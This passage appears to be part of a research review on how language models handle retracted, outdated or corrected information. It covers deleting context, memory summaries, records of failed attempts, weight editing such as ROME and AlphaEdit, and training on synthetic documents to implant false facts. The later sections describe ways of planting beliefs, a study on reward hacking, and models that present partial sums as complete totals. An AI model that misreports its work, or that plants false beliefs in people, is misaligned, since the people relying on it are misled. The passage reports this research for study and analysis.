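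PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. But it's unclear whether following the links caused this advantage. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the part that warns the model when a question assumes an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions of that kind. The test was also very simple. Each case had six memories and the same two-step chain, and the model could read up to five entries, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the links were supplied, marking the right memories only confirms that their software works.

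TRACE infers the links. It deals with an agent that leaves a shared project and returns after its teammates have changed things. A first pass looks broadly for recent events that might undermine something the agent remembers, and a second pass judges each suspected pair. Xiong and colleagues tested it on the STALE scenarios where a change undermines a memory indirectly, as when a new destination makes an old train recommendation useless. These are the overall percentages:

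| Model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9 | 54.4 |

TRACE helped all three models, but Gemini with a simpler method beat the other two with TRACE, so the choice of model matters at least as much. CUPMem, STALE's own system, goes further by revising stored records whenever new information comes in. On a smaller set of scenarios with Qwen, it scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens. On a test where updates stated outright what they replaced, TRACE brought no consistent benefit, and an agent that started again with an empty memory scored higher overall.

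In work by He and colleagues, a language model reads each message and records what it claims, what the claim rests on, and whether it revises anything earlier. Ordinary software then maintains a map of these claims and their links. In one test, a model had to re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven changes to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16% of scenarios when it read the full text, in 24% when it read retrieved passages, and in 35% with the map. On questions that required combining several facts, some of which had changed, five models scored between 4 and 13% with retrieval and between 64 and 74% with the map.

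The benchmarks supplied the updates for those maps in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted every update from raw text instead, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in the comparisons the researchers ran. But the texts in these tests are tidy lists of facts and rules. In a 13-turn debugging conversation that the researchers wrote, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, correctly identified everything a message did in only 63% of turns. Its accuracy was 30% on the four turns where a claim changed status. On long open-ended conversations, the map scored slightly higher than retrieval where someone had revised a premise (0.249 against 0.202) and made no clear difference elsewhere.

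The map also treats every link as necessary, so a conclusion that cites two supports fails if either one does. If "orders were missed" has a second, independent reason, that reason would need its own entry. Otherwise the map would withdraw the conclusion even though the customer's message still supports it.

### Can a model say what its conclusions rest on?

The easiest way to get these links could be to have the model note its reasons as it writes. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested whether such notes are accurate. Claude Sonnet read 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted, and built a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). It also merged names it judged to mean the same thing and wrote summaries of related facts. For each merge and summary, it gave a receipt in the same form as de Kleer's labels, listing alternative sets of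 evidence that would each be enough to support it.

A receipt makes a prediction that an experimenter can check. If one listed set survives the retraction, the model should still reach the conclusion without the withdrawn evidence. Choudhary removed that evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the conclusion from what was left. Answers that agreed at least four times out of five counted as a verdict. The table shows how often the receipts predicted it, first for the real retractions and then after withdrawing every fact that used a certain type of relation:

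| Receipt for | Retracted papers | Withdrawn relation |
|---|---|---|
| A merge | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary, in one list | 33% | 36% |
| Each sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

In every mistake about a whole summary, the receipt implied that the summary could stay when the model no longer endorsed it. This happened mostly because of the receipt's format. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, but the software treated each item as enough to support the entire summary, so one surviving source could keep four unsupported sentences in the summary. With a separate receipt for each sentence, the software could delete only the sentences that had lost their support.

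The retractions affected only seven whole summaries, so the 33% is a very rough estimate. Across ten more random retractions, 41% of the summary receipts wrongly kept a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 made this mistake less often than Sonnet when it built the graph, but its errors also more often kept too much than too little.

Even imperfect receipts work better than the usual practice of deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers. With no cleanup, 32.2% of test searches returned withdrawn content. The usual practice reduced this to 28.0%, using the receipts reduced it to 0.8%, and removing every summary affected by the retraction reduced it to 0.4%.

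Rebuilding the graph from the remaining papers and comparing it with the old one would not have shown what the retraction changed, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items. That is nearly five times the 6,248 that differed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers. Rerunning a conversation without the old premise and comparing the transcripts line by line has the same problem, since most of the differences will be due to chance.

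In the server log example, a user could ask the assistant to give a reason for each sentence of its incident report. If the time zone turns out to be a guess, the user can find the sentences that cite it, remove the guess, and ask several times whether each sentence still follows. Choudhary acknowledges a limit of this check: the model may still reach a conclusion by filling the gap from its weights. An assistant that assumes UTC by default would conclude "the job ran late" every time, with no evidence for it.

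## When does removing information make the answer worse?

Removing old information makes the answer worse when the information, or the fact that someone withdrew it, is still relevant to the question. For example, a report that turns out to be fake is itself evidence, and an agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may repeat it. Deletion can also remove facts the model needs for its new answer. A short note of what is still true can prevent some of these losses, but researchers have tested such notes mostly on failed attempts rather than corrected facts.

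### A retraction can be evidence

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a supplier's batteries would pass a fire test, and starts with a probability of 0.5. The supplier sends a laboratory report showing a pass, and the report turns out to be fabricated. A supplier with sound batteries has less reason to fake a report, so let the probability of fabrication be 0.1 if the batteries would pass and 0.3 if they wouldn't. With H for "the batteries would pass" and F for the fabrication, Bayes' rule gives

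P(H | F) = P(F | H) · P(H) / [ P(F | H) · P(H) + P(F | ¬H) · P(¬H) ]

= 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25

If the buyer deletes both the report and the news that it was fake, an assistant reading the remaining text goes back to a probability of 0.5. The difference between 0.5 and 0.25 can change the buyer's decision. If buying the batteries gains £10,000 when they are sound and loses £8,000 when they aren't, the purchase gains £1,000 on average at a probability of 0.5 but loses £3,500 on average at 0.25.

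Deleting both the fabricated claim and its withdrawal is harmless if the fabrication was equally likely under either hypothesis, because the two likelihoods then cancel. The server-log example is close to this case. A user who guessed "UTC" would probably have made the same guess whatever the true time zone was, so the assistant learns almost nothing about the time zone from the guess and its withdrawal.

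The battery example also shows that the clean run is not always a fair baseline. The clean run gives 0.5, so a model that correctly answers 0.25 has a residual influence of 0.25, and an experimenter would record this as a failure to disregard the report. A fairer baseline here is a context that mentions the fabrication but not the report's findings.

### Total evidence and its exceptions

The buyer who deletes the retraction breaks what philosophers call the principle of total evidence. As Schurz states it, a rational estimate of a hypothesis's probability should take into account all the relevant evidence available. If E is that total evidence, then

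P_actual(H) = P(H | E)

Schurz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* both cite page 211 of a 1950 book by Carnap for the principle. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to follow it. He proved that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, a result that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated, according to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. If EU(a | e) is the expected value of action a given evidence e, the core of the argument is

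Σ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

An agent that sees the evidence before choosing an action can still pick the one it would have committed to in advance, so seeing the evidence can't make it do worse on average.

The proof assumes that using the evidence takes no resources and that the agent weighs it correctly. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Longer contexts take more computation, and the experiments with anchors and wrong drafts show that models give old text too much weight. Keeping a retracted report therefore makes sense if missing what the retraction shows would cause a larger error than being swayed by the report. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* makes a related objection to Carnap's ideal. Many statistical procedures in use leave out some of the data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and the range of such cases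 suggests that the ideal itself is flawed.

Leaving information out can also be right for reasons other than accuracy, because the principle covers what to believe, not what a decision may depend on. A bank that must not base loans on gender has to leave it out even if gender predicts repayment, and someone who asks a chatbot to forget their address wants it gone even if keeping it would improve later answers. Sometimes leaving information out does improve accuracy. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the names gives up a little information to avoid a bias that could distort the marks more than the missing information would.

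### Agents that forget their failures

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, had models play Battleship, a game in which the player fires at cells on a grid to hit hidden ships. With a record of their earlier shots, frontier models almost never fired at the same cell twice. Without it, they aimed 77 to 91% of their shots at cells they had already tried, and Claude Opus's average number of hits fell from 6.75 to 0.375. Neither of the two Claude models mentioned that it couldn't tell where it had fired. Kwon ran only eight games per condition, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

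A miss in Battleship takes a few characters to record and rules out one cell for good. Other failed attempts are longer and less conclusive, and keeping them can backfire. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied what happens when an agent makes a faulty tool call and the software adds the call and its error message to the context. The study measured the change in the probability that the model writes the same call again:

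G = log p(failed call | context before) − log p(failed call | context after)

G is positive if the record of the failure helps, but it was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In simulated office tasks, the record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the text of the call rather than the error message.

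In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 of these tasks while Gumaan varied what the context held after a failure:

| After a failed call, the context holds | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
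| Nothing about the attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deletion was by far the worst for repetition because it restored the exact context that had produced the mistake. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the same context led to the same call. A model that samples its answers can give a different one on a second try, so the 80% figure probably doesn't apply to most chatbots. Fewer repeats didn't mean more solved tasks. Only the instruction clearly raised the success rate, and it had no clear effect on repetition.

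Evidence from software engineering agents favours deleting the record of a failed attempt unless the agent has been trained to recover from failures. *FC-SWE* (2026) measured how often an agent solved a task on its second attempt after failing the first. Without that training, the agent succeeded 11.6% of the time when it saw the failed attempt and the feedback on it, and 13.7% when it started afresh. With the training, it succeeded 19.0% of the time when it saw both and 17.0% when it started afresh. Most of the benefit came from the feedback. When the trained agent saw only its failed code, it succeeded 15.7% of the time, less often than when it started afresh.

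Remembering a failure also doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood it. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried a puzzle about unscrewing bolts after failing it. The same failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries when the researchers cleared the history, 16 of 18 when they kept it, and 15 of 18 when they replaced it with the agent's own structured account. These differences could be chance, but memory didn't prevent the mistake. In an earlier round, the agents attributed the failure to execution or observation in all 24 of their accounts, and never identified the real cause, which was that they had run out of free holes. Clearing the history isn't a reliable fix either. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), with 20 attempts per condition, a fresh context changed how the agents failed but not how often they succeeded.

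These results suggest keeping what the assistant learned from an attempt and removing the attempt itself. For example, if the assistant's first log script failed because the scheduler rejects timestamps without an offset, the rule about offsets is worth keeping in the context, but the script and its UTC logic are not.

### Losing what a correction needs

Kwon's main experiment tests what happens when a summary keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the facts behind it. In the first session, a model gets an arithmetic problem, such as the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, along with a false remark that the pens come to $27, so it answers $55 instead of $46. A second session starts with only a short memory of the first, and the user says that the pen subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking.

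Kwon compared three kinds of memory. A lossy memory keeps the conclusion ("the total is $55") without the quantities and prices. A source-first memory keeps the quantities and prices without the conclusion, and an empty memory keeps nothing. These are Grok 4.3's results:

| Memory | Right total | Wrong total | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossy | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| Empty | 0% | 0% | 100% |
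| Source-first | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lossy memory leaves out the numbers needed to recompute the total, so by design no model could get the right answer from it. But it also did worse than an empty memory. Grok declined to answer when the memory was empty, but often repeated the old total when the memory contained it, even though the user had just explained that part of the calculation was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B did this less often, giving a wrong total 17% of the time. Padding the lossy memory with neutral text until it was at least as long as the source-first memory made no difference.

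Four of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, declined to answer with either the lossy or the empty memory when free text allowed them to. When Kwon required a number, as many software tools do, GPT-5.4 gave the old total in 72% of cases with a lossy memory and Opus in 85%. With an empty memory, their guesses never matched the old total.

A lossy memory isn't always worse than an empty one. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the models took the right action 6% of the time with a lossy memory, 3% with an empty one and 76% with a source-first one. Kwon planted the errors in the main experiment, but when Llama had made the mistake itself, it declined to answer in all ten cases.

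Kwon wrote the memories in these tests from templates, but ordinary summaries lose the same kind of material. In another test, a small model summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which a dull detail, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a sum of money. As the length limit shrank, the share of errors that a second model could correct from the summary fell from 46% to zero. The summaries kept names, places and the wrong conclusion but left out the rule. When Kwon asked the first model to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.

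In the server example, if the summary says only "the job ran 90 minutes late", the assistant can't use the new information that the log time is in UTC+2. It can work out the new answer if the summary gives the log entry (23:30) and the cut-off (22:00 UTC).

A drawback of source-first memory is that missing facts are hard to notice. When the list of purchases was too long to fit, Claude Opus added up the remaining items and presented the sum as the full total in all 96 cases. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items remained, Opus mentioned the missing items or declined to answer in 94 of 96 cases, while Llama did so in only 6.

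These losses matter because agent software now routinely condenses its context, often well before the context is full, according to *Slipstream* (2026). *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three trial runs before their history was condensed. Afterwards, the average success rate was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Some of these tasks would have failed on a fourth run anyway, but probably not over 40% of them. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a software mismatch made nearly all the summaries fail and left agents with a fragment of their history. The agents redid finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30.

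### Who chooses what to delete

Even if every deletion is justified, a biased choice of what to check can bias the answer. Suppose a model has four independent reports on a yes-or-no question, each with an 80% chance of being right. Two support "yes" and two support "no", so the probability of "yes" is 0.5. A user who hopes for "yes" checks the two opposing reports, finds a real error in one, and deletes it. The probability rises to 0.8, and deleting the other as well would raise it to 0.94. The supporting reports may contain errors too, but nobody checked them. The model can't correct for this, because nothing in its context shows that the user checked only the opposing reports.

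A model that edits its own history can introduce a bias even when its edits aren't aimed at a particular answer. The agents in *LongPuzzleBench* passed their misdiagnoses on to the next attempt, and Kwon's summarising model tended to keep memorable details rather than decisive ones.

An edited record is also harder to audit. If the assistant's incident report turns out to be wrong, an investigator needs to see that the time zone was originally a guess and which statements relied on it. Deleting the guess removes this history but doesn't remove every statement based on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the same problem in agents that store rules learned from past tasks. Deleting a faulty rule doesn't revise the records of tasks the agent did using it, and the agent may later infer the same rule from those records.

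The usual reply is that the software can keep the full log outside the model's context, so that an auditor can read everything, including what was deleted and when, while the model answers from the edited version. Kwon notes that this also solves the problem of lossy memory if the system can look up the original facts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's results give some support to keeping raw records. Agents that stored them did better than agents that stored rules and summaries in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and were about a point or less behind in the other two.

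A log helps the model little if the software can't find the right part of it. When Kwon's system searched the stored conversation for the original quantities and prices, Llama recovered the right total 9% of the time, compared with 97% with a source-first memory. The conversation had stated the prices once and the wrong total many times, so the search mostly returned the wrong total. Keeping a log for auditing also defeats the purpose of deleting information for privacy.

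In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) bring stored material back only when it is relevant. Their software keeps lessons from past failures outside the agent's context and shows the agent at most five when it detects a similar failure. They first found that permanent reminders do harm. Removing all the lessons about failures from an agent's standing notes raised its average score on a simulated shopping site from 0.335 to 0.391. They then compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until Sentry guided the agent in one of them. The guided run scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25. The guidance included general advice as well as stored lessons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lessons contributed.

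### Replacing the old text with a short note

A compromise is to replace the old text with a short, neutral note. For a corrected fact, the note can state only the new value, such as "the logs are in UTC+2". If nothing else in the context reveals the old time zone, this is the clean run for a correction. A restart brief replaces a whole conversation in the same way.

The note that replaces removed information should depend on why it was removed. If a claim about the time zone was retracted, "the time zone of the logs is unknown" is safer than no note, because without one the model may assume UTC. If a report was fabricated, the note should mention that but leave out the report's figures.

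Studies of notes about failed attempts have had mixed results. Gumaan's short descriptions of the failures roughly halved the share of repeated calls, though the difference could be due to chance, and they didn't help the model solve more tasks. The wording hardly seemed to matter, since in the measurements of probability a bare "attempt 1 failed" discouraged repetition at least as well as a description of the error.

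*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) reports that agents solved more scientific coding problems when given a record of earlier failures. Agents with no memory of the failure solved 31.6% of the problems, those with a structured record of it solved 36.8%, and those with a record distilled from three failures solved 47.4%. These percentages match 6, 7 and 9 successes out of 19, which would make the first gain a single problem. The record distilled from three failures was also based on more attempts.

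A note may be just as useful without the details of the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), agents that write programs to carry out tasks had up to six attempts at each of 700 scenes. They succeeded in 89.6% of scenes with guidance compiled from their failures and in 90.1% with a fixed template for the task.

Kwon's arithmetic problems are the closest test of a neutral note about facts. When the memory contained the quantities and prices without the old total, Llama gave the right answer every time. When the memory also included the old total, Llama's accuracy fell to 95%. Claude Sonnet and Opus were right every time with either version.

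## Can a fact learned in training be replaced?

Researchers can replace a fact that a model learned in training, but the model often doesn't apply the new fact to questions that depend on it. Editing selected weights mostly changes the model's answer when it is asked about the fact directly. Stating the new fact in the context works better for questions about its consequences, although the model may abandon the fact when challenged. The most durable method is to train the model on thousands of documents that treat the new fact as true, but even this works poorly for facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

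### Three ways to replace a fact

Suppose a model's training data ended in early 2024, so it names Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister. Someone wants it to name Keir Starmer, who took over that July. The old fact isn't in the context, so deleting text from the context won't remove it.

The simplest method is to state the new fact in the context. Software can do this automatically through retrieval, which means searching a store of new facts for relevant ones whenever a question arrives. The weights stay the same, so the model needs the new fact again in every conversation.

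The second method changes selected weights, and its historical case is ROME, from 2022. Each layer of a model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's hidden state separately. ROME treats one of these parts as an associative memory, as Singh (2026) explains in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*. A weight matrix W takes in a key, which is a vector that represents the subject ("the UK's prime minister"), and returns a value, which is a vector that leads later layers to the answer. These are not the keys and values of attention. If k is the subject's key and v* is a value that produces the new answer, the edit has to find a change Δ such that

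(W + Δ)k = v*

Let r = v* − Wk be the difference between the value the edit needs and the one the layer now returns. ROME uses a rank-one change, Δ = r·uᵀ, where u is a vector with uᵀk = 1. For any other key k′, the value then shifts by

Δk′ = (uᵀk′) · r

So the edit leaves another fact intact only if uᵀk′ is zero or close to it. In an invented example, let the edited fact have the key k = (1, 0) and a neighbouring fact the key k′ = (0.6, 0.8). The edit works with either u = (1, 0) or u = (1, −0.75). The first choice gives the neighbour 60% of the same shift, while the second doesn't move it, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

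AlphaEdit, a more recent method, collects the keys of the knowledge to preserve in a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ that satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. This protects other facts, but nothing in these equations updates the facts that follow from the new one.

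The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on generated texts that treat the new fact as true. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a language model starts from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, then plans, writes and revises documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these two precautions, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

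### Ripple effects

When one fact changes, some related facts should change with it and others should stay the same. Researchers call the effects of an edit on these other facts ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model so that the musician Prince has a different sibling:

| Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | The new sibling |
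| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark, contains many questions of this kind. Singh, an independent researcher, used it to compare several editing methods with his own, INLAY, which stores new answers outside the weights and raises their probability when they seem relevant to a question. He had concluded from an earlier, less controlled comparison that INLAY was worse than weight editing at preserving facts, so he repeated the comparison with the same 100 edits for every method and checked that each edit had taken effect.

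These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, as shares of correct answers. The overall score gives the first column twice the weight of the second.

| Method | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0425 | 0.3716 | 0.1522 |
| New fact supplied by retrieval | 0.4533 | 0.4076 | 0.4381 |
| INLAY | 0.3458 | 0.1699 | 0.2871 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2060 | 0.0928 | 0.1683 |
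| ROME | 0.1646 | 0.1067 | 0.1453 |

Retrieval clearly did best, and it also came first on GPT-J, an older model. Singh had no obvious reason to favour retrieval, since it beat his own method. ROME scored slightly lower overall than the unedited model, because the damage to facts that should have stayed outweighed the gain on facts that should have changed. AlphaEdit preserved even fewer of the facts that should have stayed, although it is designed to protect other knowledge. A likely reason is that many of the questions testing these facts are about the edited subject itself. Questions about Prince's mother and Prince's sibling share a subject, so their keys may be too similar for the edit to change one answer without changing the other.

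The ranking reverses on CounterFact, a benchmark that tests the edited fact, rewordings of it and similar facts about other subjects. On the same model, ROME produced the new answer for 99.7% of 2,000 edits, and retrieval did so for 79.8% of 5,000. A developer who looked only at CounterFact would choose ROME and might not notice that the model was wrong about the consequences of each edit.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found the same gap by sorting the RippleEdits questions in a different way. For about a third of them, the answer appears word for word in the new fact, so a model can get them right by copying. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a model with one billion parameters, on questions whose answers should reflect the edit:

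| Method | Answer appears in the new fact | Answer doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| New fact placed before the question | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the new fact very well but didn't improve its answers about the fact's consequences at all. PropMEND, the researchers' own method, trains a second network to adjust each weight update so that the edited model can answer follow-up questions. It was as accurate as placing the fact before the question. In a further test, the edited model answered 64.0% of follow-up questions correctly when they resembled PropMEND's training examples, but only 17.7% when the people or places and the kinds of relation were both new.

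Liu and colleagues point out that many RippleEdits questions concern obscure facts, so a low score doesn't always mean that an edit failed to spread. For example, a model that never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well it has learned that Starmer is prime minister.

Huang and colleagues tested five weight editors on GPT-J, including ROME and AlphaEdit. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost 64.7% of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. These figures aren't comparable with Singh's, because in his test the unedited GPT-J got only 17% of the questions about facts that should stay the same right, so no edit could have made it lose 65%. Both studies still found that weight editing misses consequences of the edited fact and damages neighbouring facts. In Huang and colleagues'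 data, the damage was greatest where a subject's neighbouring facts were most tightly clustered inside the model, although this was only a correlation.

### Why editing inherits the problems of belief revision

Knowledge editing usually aims to give the model a new answer and keep its other beliefs consistent with that answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes editing a form of belief revision, a problem philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. The paper lists 12 open problems.

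The right result of an edit is sometimes unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and no accepted theory determines how likely each option should become. The right response to new evidence also depends on what a reasoner already believes, and researchers rarely check this in the model they edit. An edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or a reason, which a person would want before accepting it.

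Other problems concern the model. A model trained on many authors' work may imitate their various beliefs instead of holding a single set of its own, and then it isn't clear whose belief an edit changes. The model may also never have learned to revise its beliefs. It learns from a fixed collection of text, so there is little reason to expect that a few training steps on one new sentence will make it rationally update the rest of its beliefs.

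Hase and colleagues also criticise the usual tests of editing, which mostly replace true facts with false ones. Earlier research found that inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting a model's mistake, so these tests may make editing look more useful than it is.

To compare an edited model with an ideal reasoner, the researchers built a simplified world in which they could calculate the right answers. They used real names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects which occupations are likely. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates the probability of a person's occupation by considering each place u where the person might have studied:

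p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | u) · p(u | person)

Suppose an edit raises a model's probability that someone studied at a particular university to 0.95. If 60% of that university's former students are politicians, compared with 10% of people who studied elsewhere, the model's probability that this person is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575. These numbers are invented, but the researchers used the same calculation.

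The researchers then edited the language model and looked at cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a linked question. Before the edit, the model answered 97% of the linked questions correctly. Afterward, it gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time but the right linked answer only 1% of the time. Most of the drop presumably comes from the model keeping outdated answers, since its answers about other people barely changed. For example, one edit changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference.

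The language model had only 83 million parameters, and the study used just one editing method, a small fine-tuning update. Even before the edit, the model didn't use words such as "not" and "or" consistently. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, so the 1% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models.

An edit can therefore change the direct answer without changing what followed from the old one, and so can a correction in a conversation. But after a correction, the model can reason from the new sentence in its context. The edited model had learned the woman's occupation from separate sentences, and nothing in the edit linked it to her university. This may be why stating a fact in the context did better in Singh's and Liu and colleagues' tests.

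### How deeply does a model hold the new fact?

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly depend on it. Robustness is whether the model keeps the fact when it examines its own beliefs or someone challenges the fact. The third measure is whether the model's hidden states represent the fact the same way they represent true statements.

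The researchers implanted 24 false facts, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared AlphaEdit, synthetic document fine-tuning, and the most convincing of 20 system prompts (instructions placed at the start of the context).

To test whether models would use the fact in other tasks, researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the fact through a prompt or documents mostly used it, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

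Only document training passed the robustness tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting a document-trained reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

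The researchers also trained a probe on the model's hidden states for ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the facts implanted by prompts or documents as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. Prompting therefore did well on this test, even though the study's introduction describes prompted facts as represented differently from genuine knowledge.

That description fits a stricter test better. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from the true ones. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones implanted through documents: all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier recent events. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that a probe detects. The synthetic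 documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to this difference.

Facts that contradict basic world knowledge were brittle even after document training. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the true inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text. This is probably because the weights hold many other facts that fit only the true law, such as those about planetary orbits. Training on the documents doesn't replace all of these facts, so a question that draws on them can also bring up evidence against the false law.

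This weakness matters less for real updates, because they are usually plausible. A change of prime minister, for example, is much closer to the recent events that document training implanted well than to a new law of gravity.

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, so their results may not extend to broader attitudes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the wider bad behaviour that can develop when a model learns to reward hack. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model that appears to hold an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may express the belief only in some contexts.

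Document training also needs a new run for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field before each document, then tested it with facts that were not in the training data.

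The belief rate counts only answers that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, so its low rate doesn't mean that it ignored the prompt. Someone who supplies a genuine update may well prefer an answer that names its source.

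When the user objected twice, a model trained with the new method still gave up the fact more often than one given ordinary training on documents about that fact alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt raised the rate further. But Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

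The new method's one clear advantage was that the model kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which the models trained on a single fact had lost. Thoroughly teaching a model one falsehood can therefore make it worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones in general.

### When the context and the weights disagree

Stating a new fact in the context leaves the old one in the weights, so the model has two answers available. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives an example in which the sentence "The capital of France is London" precedes a question about France.

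When the context contradicts a fact learned in training, a model may follow either one. Models often ignore the context, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, but they can also rely too much on retrieved text, according to research cited in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). Which one a model follows depends partly on how prominent the subject was in the training data and on how the context expresses the claim. The same conflict can affect a model that grades other models' answers, if the reference answer it receives contradicts what it learned in training.

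Early research found some attention heads that seemed always to favour the context and others that seemed always to favour the weights. If those roles were fixed, developers could steer a model by strengthening one group. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which the heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer the model towards either source.

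A model's weights can also encode conflicting information, so that the model answers differently when someone rewords the question. Editing the weights to change a fact but not its consequences can create such a conflict. For example, the model might name Starmer as prime minister but give the Conservatives as the prime minister's party.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, studied how to make a model return to what it learned in training after someone has put a false fact in the context, as software might do by secretly adding text to a user's question. The false facts came with worked examples that taught the model to prefer them, and the three models tested still gave their original answer in only 0.6 to 2.2% of cases.

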